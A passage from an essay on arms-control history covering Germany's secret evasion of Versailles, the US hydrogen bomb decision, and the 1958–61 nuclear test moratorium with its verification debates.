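Edelman and Goldman disagree less than they seem to. Edelman quotes Kaufman's conclusion that arms limitation will fail "without corresponding political détente," and Goldman would probably agree. They differ mainly over whether limits do harm once détente has ended. John Jordan, who studied the ships the five navies built between 1922 and 1930, does not think the treaty was disastrous for any of them, according to StrategyPage's review of *Warships After Washington*. But the most damaging American delays came after 1930.

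### Germany's secret rearmament

The victors of the First World War imposed arms limits on Germany in the Treaty of Versailles, which cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines, heavy artillery and poison gas. An Inter-Allied Control Commission sent inspectors to oversee the destruction of weapons and the conversion of arms factories.

In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, Johnson (2024) uses German and Soviet archives to reconstruct how the German army evaded these rules. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, partnered with Soviet Russia, which also hated the postwar order and wanted Poland destroyed. From 1925 Germany leased an airfield at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, to train aircrew and test prototypes. The two armies also opened sites for poison gas and a tank warfare school near Kazan, to which Krupp, Daimler and other firms sent engineers. The Soviets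 got access to German technology and training for their officers.

Few people were involved. *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier War on the Rocks article by Johnson, puts the number of German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers who passed through Lipetsk at nearly 1,000 in total. Many of the factories that German firms took over in Russia failed. But the testing grounds let Germany keep up with foreign technology at a fraction of what other armies spent, and Johnson traces the designs of most of Germany's wartime tanks to Kazan. When Hitler took power in 1933, he inherited trained instructors, tested prototypes and a plan to expand to 21 divisions. Within two years he had tripled the army and brought back conscription and an air force.

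Johnson argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the secret programs. That is hard to prove, since Germany had the largest industrial economy in Europe outside the Soviet Union and would have rebuilt an army somehow. The programs probably sped up the rebuilding. Still, Germany in 1932 was much weaker than it would have been without Versailles, with no openly organized air force and an army far smaller than France's. So the treaty held Germany back for more than a decade even though Germany cheated throughout. Versailles also left Britain and France free to arm as they wished, so its limits did not force them to be weak in the 1930s.

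### What the Allies knew

The Allies did not know everything about the bases, but they knew enough to act. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that German-funded plants in Russia were shipping munitions to the German army. The revelation brought down the German government. The next month the Allies withdrew the Control Commission at Britain's request. The Commission wrote in its final report that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming." A second scandal, in 1928, exposed work on submarines and aircraft, along with a navy-funded film studio and a scheme to extract gold from seawater. Again the Allies did nothing. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson calls the Allies' inaction one of the most surprising findings of his research.

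This is a nearly pure case of Iklé's problem, in which violations are detected but nobody responds. Johnson gives several reasons. By 1927 Britain saw Germany as a possible partner, while France saw it as a future enemy. France was more willing to act but could not act alone. The United States had rejected the Versailles treaty and was indifferent, while British and American companies wanted German and Soviet business. Disarmament was popular with voters, and a rule required British planners to assume there would be no major war for ten years. When France asked for closer military cooperation, Britain referred it to the League of Nations.

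By the time Germany was rearming openly, responding had become much more expensive. France cut its army by 10 percent in 1933 and began serious rearmament only in 1936. When German troops marched into the demilitarized Rhineland that year, the French chief of staff told his government that the army might be able to respond in about a year, if it got the money. Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, writes that no state forcefully objected when Germany abandoned the Versailles limits.

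There were also intelligence failures. Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, an article on the German air force in a CIA journal, argues that a British analyst in 1938 would have been unwise to consider only evidence from Hitler's years in power, because the deception had begun long before. Johnson thinks Western leaders underestimated German technology because they had not grasped what the work in Russia achieved. Better estimates might have worried Western leaders more, but it is less clear that Britain and France would then have agreed on what to do.

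### The 1935 naval agreement

In June 1935 Britain made its own deal with Hitler, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which let Germany build up to 35 percent of Britain's surface tonnage and a higher percentage of its submarine tonnage. Versailles had banned German submarines, so Britain was legalizing a violation it had not stopped. Johnson attributes the agreement partly to a British belief that Germany was already ahead in the arms race and that Britain had to placate or delay Hitler while it caught up.

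Germany broke this agreement as well. It reported the battleship *Bismarck* as a 35,000-ton ship, but the design exceeded the limit by 7,600 tons, according to NavWeaps. The Admiralty's chief ship designer took the broad, shallow hull that Germany reported as a sign that the ship was meant for the Baltic, against Russia. By early 1937 some naval intelligence officers suspected that the figures were false. Their suspicions had little effect, and Weapons and Warfare suggests this was because the government was trying to appease Hitler and proof of cheating would have created pressure to spend more on British ships. *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (Maiolo, 1996) studies the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy in these years.

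The extra tonnage made *Bismarck* a tougher ship, but it did not change the naval balance. Germany entered the war in 1939 well short of the 35 percent it was allowed, and the British navy sank *Bismarck* on its first combat voyage. The agreement did more harm to relations between Britain and France. As late as 1938, British officials withheld basic technical information about the German navy from the French, on the grounds that sharing it would break faith with Germany.

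## The proposal not to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

American leaders considered holding back from building the hydrogen bomb, but decided against it and raced. Historians can therefore study what happened without an agreement, but can only guess what restraint would have led to. For the naval treaties, they have a record of restraint and have to guess at the race that might have replaced it.

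The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The physicist Herbert York (1975) points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years after the war. Official Washington was still astonished and wanted to respond. Some people proposed more uranium, more bombs and more ways of delivering them. Others wanted to develop the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, as fast as possible. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

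### The advisers' answer

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, even though they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected largely on moral grounds, because a hydrogen bomb had no upper limit on its power and so its main use would be to kill civilians over a vast area.

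The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. It asked for more bomb material, more weapons for battlefield use and continued work on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

Members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how the United States should forgo the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wanted President Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. According to *In any light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Oppenheimer and Conant opposed the bomb even if the Soviets built one, while Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would then have to build it too. Oppenheimer's and Fermi's opposition was recent. They had supported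 the weapon during the war, turned against it in late 1945 and supported it again from 1947.

Both groups answered the objection that the Soviets might go ahead anyway. The majority doubted that Moscow would have the bomb within a decade, though it took six years, and thought an American program would not deter a Soviet one. They also argued that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of fission bombs. Fermi and Rabi also relied on the stockpile, but added that a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it and other countries could probably detect the test.

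The majority's answer doesn't depend on the Soviets falling behind or holding back. If that answer is right, the United States could have tolerated even a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs.

### The case for going ahead

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had already written to his colleagues on 5 October asking that, to stay ahead, they make a "quantum jump" on the scale of the original atomic bomb project. His most important scientific ally was Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942. In 1945 Teller had told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. According to York, the advocates thought giving up the Super would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. The chemist Harold Urey unhappily came to the same view, saying the country should not "intentionally lose the armaments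 race" (longer quotation in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors*, 2011).

McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that renouncing it would not stop others from developing it. They asked only for a clear determination to be second to none, not for a crash program.

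The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In their report to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they asked whether the country should now develop a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. Truman passed the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. Bundy writes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to hope he would.

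The final meeting, on 31 January 1950, lasted seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to giving the Soviets secrets from Los Alamos, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

It was reasonable for Truman to start by asking whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They could, and did, but that answer settled very little. It left open how soon they would have built one if America had waited, and what they could have gained from being first. Nobody at the meeting seems to have raised either question.

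### York's alternative worlds

York had helped to build these weapons as the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos on hydrogen bombs. In 1975 he tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and kept working on a hydrogen bomb, and that the United States would have followed the rest of the advice and improved its fission bombs.

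Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design early in 1951. The United States tested a device based on it, called Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. Mike yielded 10 megatons, but it weighed more than 50 tons and was a proof of concept, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) notes in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*. In the same month the United States tested King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super.

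In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. The bomb, which Americans called Joe 4, yielded about 400 kilotons, less than King, and Soviet designers could not have scaled it up to megatons. In March 1954 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could readily carry, and in November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first multimegaton bomb.

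York then considered what would have happened without the Super program. The Soviets would still have tested Joe 4 in August 1953. But the Americans would already have tested King, perhaps earlier than they really did, because the 1952 test series had to wait for the much more complicated Mike. The Soviets would therefore have caught up with the largest American bomb without passing it.

In this scenario, American scientists learn at once that Joe 4 was partly thermonuclear, and Washington starts the crash program it had turned down in 1950. In reality, 33 months passed between Truman's announcement and the Mike test. A similar interval after Joe 4 would put the American test in about April 1956. York expected the work to go somewhat faster because a Soviet success would have brought the program broader support than it had in 1950, theorists would have had three more years to think, the 1951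 test of boosting would have supplied real data, and computers had improved greatly. He therefore put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956.

The two alternative worlds differ only in when the Soviets test a multimegaton bomb. In the "worst plausible" world they do so in November 1955, as they did in reality. In the "most probable" world they take until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test they don't learn that a much better design exists until the Americans finally test one.

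| World | First American multimegaton test | First Soviet multimegaton test | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Roughly 1 to 3 years |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

In the worst plausible world, the United States loses its whole three-year lead through restraint. York argues that this would have mattered little, because a country usually needs years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. Wellerstein puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones, and adds that the Americans had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. They also had King for the few targets that required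 a very large explosion.

The near tie in the bottom row depends on how quickly the Americans could have responded. In the earlier formula for how much of a lead survives cheating, detection time is almost zero in this case, and York estimated the response time at 25 to 32 months. The Soviets took 27 months to get from Joe 4 to a true hydrogen bomb. If the Americans had needed a year longer than York estimated, the Soviet Union would have been the only country with a tested multimegaton bomb for 10 to 17 months.

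### Would anyone have found the design?

Wellerstein is more or less convinced by York but asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash program. The idea came out of intense work. New calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design was hopeless, and the better idea emerged during the final calculations for a 1951 test that the government had added in response to the Soviet bomb. Without that pressure, American theorists might have spent the early 1950s refining a bomb that could not work.

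The people closest to the discovery disagreed about how hard it was. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) compares their accounts. In a secret assessment in 1952, Bethe called the discovery "largely accidental" and doubted that anyone in America except Teller could have made it. Teller replied that the discovery was a fairly slight modification of ideas known in 1946. He later testified that if Los Alamos had pursued the problem seriously after the war, it would have had the bomb in 1947.

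If Bethe was right that finding the idea took a lucky accident, York had no good reason to assume that the Americans would find it on schedule after 1953, but the Soviets would have needed such an accident too. If Teller was right, either side could have found it by looking. A long Soviet monopoly would have required the idea to be hard for the Americans to find and easy for the Soviets.

Soviet documents released since York wrote make that unlikely, though not absurd. According to Gorelik, a group under Yakov Zeldovich had worked since 1946 on the "Tube", a design derived from Teller's original through espionage. In June 1948 the government added a second group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. Within months he proposed a different bomb, the "Layer Cake", which became Joe 4. The Americans learned in 1950 that their version of the Tube was a dead end, but the Soviets didn't learn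 this about theirs until the end of 1953.

But the Soviets also had a clue. A 1948 report from Fuchs contained part of what became the successful idea, but Zeldovich missed its importance. In March 1949 the project's scientific head asked to show the intelligence material to Sakharov's group. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet nuclear project, refused. Gorelik thinks Sakharov was by then better prepared than Teller to understand what Fuchs had sent. Had Beria agreed, the Soviet Union might have had a true hydrogen bomb well before 1955, a worse outcome than York's worst plausible world. This is probably the best argument that Truman's program was worth having as insurance, though nobody in Washington knew about the episode.

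The United States might have abandoned a renunciation anyway once it had a good design. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he could not imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

### Stalin and the American example

The best-known witness against restraint is Sakharov, who had become a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize by the time he wrote. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik quotes, he found strong arguments for Teller's position. Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. They would have taken any American halt, temporary or permanent, as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. In either case, they would have avoided the supposed trap and tried to "immediately use the stupidity of the enemy."

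According to a notice of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* by the bookseller Amok Dispatch, Holloway also doubts that the Soviets would have reciprocated American restraint, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". In Holloway's account, Stalin expected an eventual war with the West but did not fear an imminent American attack. He wanted nuclear weapons for that war and, in the short term, to resist Western political pressure over the postwar settlement. An American promise not to build one type of bomb would have done little to address either concern.

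These two sources are not fully independent. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that his research included meeting Sakharov and Yulii Khariton, the Soviet project's scientific head. Sakharov was a designer who did not sit in on Stalin's decisions, so he was inferring what the leaders would have thought. But the dates support him, because the Soviet Union had two groups working on hydrogen bombs well before Truman made any decision. Bundy also found no evidence of Soviet hesitation.

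Sakharov's evidence about whether the Soviet Union would have raced weakens the majority's hope of limiting war "by example". It does not undermine York's calculation, because York had already assumed that Stalin would exploit the restraint, and the evidence is little help in judging whether the Soviet Union would have won.

Stalin died in March 1953. In York's most hopeful scenario, without a crash program, neither side would have found the design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders might then have agreed not to build the bomb. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

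### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it failed politically. In both of York's alternative worlds, the Soviets set off a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, after an American president has publicly declined to build one, and the Americans have no megaton bomb to respond with for at least two years. Bundy thought any president would have suffered very heavy political damage. Strauss's later remarks suggest what critics would have said. Even though the United States had tested first, he insisted that it might never have had time to catch up if it had waited for the Soviet test. Bundy thought Truman decided correctly, given the choice presented to him.

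Bundy argued that Truman should have had another choice, which was to offer the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests large enough to release debris into the international atmosphere. Monitors could have checked compliance with the methods that had just detected the first Soviet bomb, without entering Soviet territory. Theorists on both sides could have kept working, but without a test neither government could have been confident that it had a weapon. Fermi and Rabi's pledge already contained most of this. Fermi later testified that one should have tried to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

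Judged by the theory of cheating, this proposal is much stronger than the majority's. The chance of detecting a violation would have been high. The monitoring would have revealed nothing about Soviet bases, so it would have avoided the conflict between transparency and security that causes many agreements to fail. And because American theorists could have continued their work, the United States would have been in a stronger position to respond to a violation.

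A ban on thermonuclear tests would still have had problems. Negotiators would have had to decide which tests counted as thermonuclear. The advisers who opposed the Super strongly favored the American boosting experiment of 1951, which involved fusion. The Layer Cake involved fusion too, on a larger scale. Either side could also have prepared a test in secret and then broken the agreement by carrying it out.

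Sakharov dismissed such an agreement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). He may well have been right that Stalin would not have kept one. But an agreement carried less risk than unconditional renunciation. If Stalin had refused, the United States could have gone ahead with the bomb a few months late. If he had signed and then tested, Washington would probably have known within weeks.

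No one in the government studied the proposal, which Bundy attributes mainly to the mood of the cold war. Truman and Acheson had learned to distrust the Soviet Union, and that familiar danger worried them more than a weapon nobody yet knew how to make. Bundy also blames the hostility between the bomb's supporters and opponents, and Truman's failure to study the matter himself. Secrecy contributed too, because the advisers kept quiet as instructed while the bomb's supporters lobbied. The staff working for Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal stuck to their own agencies' concerns. Oppenheimer and Acheson had helped write the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviets had harshly rejected, and they knew how dangerous it was to look soft on inspection. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less binding than the 1946 one would cause too much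 argument to get through the government in time.

The idea came back in 1952, in the State Department's panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war. At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised not to either. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he offered this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. Its attraction was that the United States could tell whether the Soviets kept their word without inspections.

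John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that Washington had been telling the world that disclosure and verification must come first. He argued that a proposal without inspection would suggest that inspection was not essential. His objection concerned the American negotiating position, not whether the ban would have worked, and this ban happened not to need inspection. The group agreed that the idea deserved careful study. It also agreed to try to recruit a secretary for the panel and had Bundy in mind, so he was not a detached observer when he wrote his essay 30 years later.

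Bush then urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test. He believed that a ban was possible only before either side had tested, because a test would leave only one side with the weapon. Acheson would not try to stop a program with so much momentum, and nobody took the proposal to Truman. Mike went off three days before the presidential election. In hindsight, a delay would have done little harm, because the Soviets were three years from a comparable test. American officials could not have known that, but they also never tried to estimate how much harm a delay would do.

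### Did the first test help the Soviets?

Bush also wanted to postpone the test because he was sure that the Soviets would study Mike's debris to learn about its design, as American scientists had done with the first Soviet bomb, learning a good deal. If the Soviets did, testing helped them catch up, and restraint would have protected the American lead in at least this respect.

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that the Soviets may have learned how to build a hydrogen bomb from the fallout of Mike, the American test of 1952. Bethe told them in an interview that competent Soviet scientists could have inferred the central idea of the Teller-Ulam design from that fallout. He thought that analyzing the debris and building a bomb would take about three years, which was the time between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955. He also said that British scientists had found the idea this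 way, using debris from the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had shared with them. Bethe thought the Soviets had probably done the same with Mike's debris but admitted that he could not prove it.

A Soviet document, however, suggests that Mike's debris did not reveal the right design to Soviet scientists. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes work on the American tests of spring 1954 as the first systematic Soviet study of such debris. Soviet scientists had collected only traces of material from Mike, and not until March 1953, months after the explosion. They still put its yield at 17 megatons, when it was about 10. The Soviets also kept working on the Tube, the wrong design, until the end of 1953, which they would hardly have done if Mike's debris had revealed the right one.

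The debris from 1954 is harder to rule out as a source. Soviet aircraft collected it, and Sakharov and his colleagues found their version of the idea that same year. However, the scientists who analyzed it mainly wanted to learn whether the bombs were thermonuclear and what materials they contained. How the Soviet designers found the idea is still in dispute, partly because Sakharov described it ambiguously, though he was clear about his earlier inventions, as Gorelik notes in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*.

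York's argument for a later Soviet bomb does not depend on the fallout. He thought the Soviets could tell simply from Mike's enormous yield that a much better design existed. On 2 December 1952, a month after the test, Beria ordered every effort to finish the Layer Cake, because he had information that the Americans had tested something of that type. So Mike did spur the Soviets on, but at first toward a bomb that could never have matched it. That makes York's estimate of a delay to 1957 or 1958 look less secure, since the Soviets evidently learned less from Mike than he supposed. However, they later had both Joe 4's limits and the American tests of 1954 as evidence that they needed something better. If America had held back, they would have had only Joe 4's limits.

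## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

In November 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. Six years earlier, Vannevar Bush had suggested a halt that needed no inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a large series it had been preparing for months.

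On 31 March 1958, after an extensive series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain continued, and the Soviet Union complained in a letter to the United Nations that the Americans alone had set off about fifty bombs since the announcement. That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

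The talks opened on 31 October. All three countries had hurried through tests in the preceding weeks, and the Soviets conducted a few more in the first week of the talks, failing to meet the American condition for a pause. On 7 November Eisenhower declared that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the pause for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet tests then stopped.

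### What each side had promised

NZPA's *Atom Tests* reported that on 28 August 1959 the Soviet government made its own promise not to test again "if the Western Powers do not resume", and that only their resumption would free it from this pledge.

The American suspension was due to run out at the end of that year. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance. That was the only promise Washington had made for the last 20 months of the pause. Eisenhower also said that the United States would continue its weapons research and laboratory experiments.

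France had not joined the moratorium, and it began testing in the Sahara in February 1960. When the Soviet government announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, it cited the French tests as one reason. In the announcement, which the Soviet ambassador Zorin (1961) sent to the United Nations, it asked how Washington and London would have reacted if Czechoslovakia had been testing while everyone else abstained. It conceded that the French explosions were still fairly small, but said it had warned that it would have to resume if France did not stop. It also accused the United States of being on the verge of underground tests and looking for a pretext.

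It is most accurate to say that the Soviet Union broke its own promise, with about a day's notice, but did not violate an agreement, because none existed. Washington had declared itself free to test almost two years earlier. Moscow, however, had publicly pledged not to resume testing unless the "Western Powers" did, and neither the United States nor Britain had resumed. Moscow used France's tests as an excuse. France could reasonably be counted among the Western Powers, but it had not "resumed" testing, since it had never tested before 1960. Moscow also waited 18 months after the first French explosion before testing again.

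American analysts partly foresaw this. They wrote in 1959 that if Moscow ever felt an overriding need to test after signing a ban, it would probably accuse a Western power of breaking the agreement and present its own tests as retaliation (State Department's *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, 1959). But they saw no such need then, and thought Moscow would not resume testing for the time being unless the United States did.

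The Soviet accusation about American plans had some basis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in late July 1961 President Kennedy ordered preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962". In early August he told the National Security Council that the country should clearly resume testing fairly soon, but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem. The Soviets removed that problem by resuming tests first.

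### How far could secret tests get?

Throughout the pause, American officials worried more about hidden tests than about an open resumption of testing. On 2 March 1961 a panel of scientists and officers under James Fisk, the president of Bell Laboratories, reported on this risk to Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy. Its members included Herbert York and Harold Brown. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2* set out three cases.

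| | United States | Soviet Union | What the panel expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I: no ban | Tests freely | Tests freely | Both eventually reach similar weapons |
| Case II: both comply | No tests | No tests | The United States starts with some advantage, which leaks narrow |
| Case III: one side cheats | No tests | Hides as much testing as is technically possible | The Soviet Union gains, mostly in small battlefield weapons |

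The panel mainly compared one-sided cheating with unrestricted testing, its no-agreement baseline. It stressed that the cheating case represented the greatest possible risk and was not a forecast. For that case, the panel assumed that the Soviets would test weapons of up to 50 kilotons underground and 200 kilotons in outer space, undetected by the monitoring network proposed at Geneva.

Underground tests were hard to identify. American instruments had a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet explosion of five kilotons in the lower atmosphere. They could also detect underground explosions of five to ten kilotons, but only a visit to the site could distinguish these from earthquakes.

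Decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, would make the problem worse. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks its surroundings, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation worked out the theory, and American officials called the cavity the "Latter hole". In principle, the cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

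Digging the hole would have been hard. Fisk's panel studied a 50-kiloton test in a spherical cavity 400 feet across and 2,000 feet underground. The diggers would have had to remove and hide about 1.3 million cubic yards of rock or salt. That cavity is too small to fully decouple a 50-kiloton explosion, but it would weaken the signal by a factor of about 75, making the explosion look like one of about 0.7 kilotons. After six years, the Geneva network would have had an even chance of locating a blast of 0.6 to 1.8 kilotons in the places it covered worst, so the test would have been near the limit of what the network could detect.

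Such a test would cost roughly $7 million, three to five times the normal price, if the tester used each hole three times. More importantly, construction and cover-up would take two to five years. Tests in deep space would cost three to ten times as much as ordinary ones and would first require a program of two to four years. Only small underground tests, below the detection threshold without any special cavity, were cheap and quick to hide. Hiding large tests therefore lowers the cheat's speed in the earlier calculation of how much of a lead a cheat can take.

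Experts disagreed about how practical decoupling was. Burr and Montford report that McCloy thought the difficulties of digging the hole it required were "almost insurmountable", while Brown wrote in December 1959 that decoupling was much easier than people had thought.

### What the cheat would win

For long-range weapons, Fisk's panel expected free testing to make both sides' missiles harder to destroy. Lighter warheads would allow smaller, mobile missiles and leave room for decoys to confuse a defense. If only the Soviets tested, in secret, they would eventually be better able to attack American missiles than under free testing, which would weaken the American deterrent to the same degree. Whether this mattered depended on how close the United States was to losing its ability to strike back, and the members disagreed about how likely that was. Existing bombs were so destructive that bigger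 ones would do little more damage to cities.

The panel also calculated that doubling a warhead's yield helps about as much against missile silos and other hardened targets as making missiles land 20 percent closer to them. Engineers can improve accuracy without nuclear tests.

The panel thought that nuclear tests were mostly irrelevant to missile defense. A defender's main problem was to find and track incoming warheads among decoys at a bearable cost, and the panel doubted that anyone would solve it. The Soviets had already tested warheads suitable for missile defense, while the United States probably knew more about how high-altitude explosions blind radars.

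Cheating would have helped most with tactical weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, because much remained to be invented and small tests were the easiest to conceal. With secret tests of no more than one kiloton, the Soviets could achieve every foreseen improvement in weapons up to 20 to 50 kilotons, while the Americans would be limited to calculations and laboratory work. But the United States would have a large stock of bomb material by 1965 to 1970, so it could make do with less efficient weapons. The panel reached no consensus on how much the Soviet advantage would matter in a limited war.

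General Herbert Loper, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, accepted the findings on detection and evasion but refused to endorse the section on military consequences. He argued that because the United States knew so little about Soviet forces, more powerful warheads would provide a margin of safety. He considered one-sided cheating the worst of the three cases for the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff backed him. According to the notes to McCloy's *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*, they thought the report paid too little attention to possible breakthroughs and to the need for tests to keep weapons safe and reliable. Loper and the rest of the panel had the same evidence but disagreed about how much the country should do to guard against what nobody knew.

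### No proof either way

Four months later Kennedy asked a second panel, led by the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whether the United States needed to resume testing. Its members included Fisk, Hans Bethe and the heads of both American weapons laboratories. The panel endorsed the relevant parts of the earlier report almost without exception. Its summary appears in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*.

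The panel did not know whether the Soviets had tested in secret since 1958. Some activity looked suspicious but fitted other technical work equally well. It found that none of the tests under discussion was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical. Its forecasts for the American lead were as follows:

- If neither side tested, the United States would keep some technological superiority for a while.
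- If both sides tested, they would probably reach about the same level in the relatively near future.
- If only the Soviets tested, secretly and extensively, they could be ahead in as little as three to four years.

The Joint Chiefs wanted open testing, but that was also expected to end the American lead. By this reckoning, a pause that both sides observed was the best way to preserve that lead, which made sense because the United States had carried out close to 200 tests and the Soviet Union, by a Soviet diplomat's count, only 70. The technical case for resuming tests depended heavily on whether the Soviets were cheating.

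There was no good evidence that the Soviets were testing during the moratorium. Fisk's panel had written that intelligence did not support the claim that they had violated it, though they could have. Brown, in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering*, agreed that the evidence was inconclusive and concluded that it was prudent to assume the Soviets might be testing. That is a defensible way to plan, but a government that assumes cheating whenever it cannot rule it out will never be satisfied with an underground test ban without inspections, even if the other side is honest.

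### The tests of autumn 1961

Counts of the Soviet series differ because the people counting had different information. By 6 October French sources had counted 18 tests (NZPA-Reuter's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*). American analysts gave a "Joe" number to each Soviet explosion they detected. That winter, Bethe's group of weapons experts discussed explosions from Joe 80 to Joe 116, which makes 37 if every number in between belongs to the series. Russia's official list, published in 1996, has 59 tests for 1961. Many of those missing from the American count were probably small, since American instruments could easily fail to detect an explosion of a few kilotons. Burr and Montford's figure of more than 200 covers both countries' tests in 1961 and 1962.

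The Soviets announced a yield of 50 megatons for their largest bomb, while American experts put it at 58. The bomb, a scaled-down version of a 100-megaton weapon, shocked the world, but the work on smaller bombs was more useful.

Bethe, Foster and colleagues, in *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16* (1962), called the technology in the Soviet tests highly sophisticated. Twelve of the tests yielded between 1.5 and 5 megatons, a range that suits missile warheads, and the group thought these twelve must have taught the Soviets a great deal about how hydrogen bombs work. The debris from three of them differed markedly from that of the others. More than half of the small explosions that left debris showed signs of boosting, which the Soviets had used much less before.

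The Soviet series was a smaller advance than this suggests. Three of the low-megaton tests seem to have been proof tests of 1958 designs, and another used a bomb that closely resembled one from that year. At least two more bombs were modest but significant improvements. The Soviets still needed more tests to match American technology in the lightest warheads. At a meeting in Washington on 22 November, officials heard that the Soviets had caught up with the United States in some aspects of hydrogen-bomb technology and perhaps passed it, but that the position in tactical weapons was unknown (the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*).

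### Breakout without proven cheating

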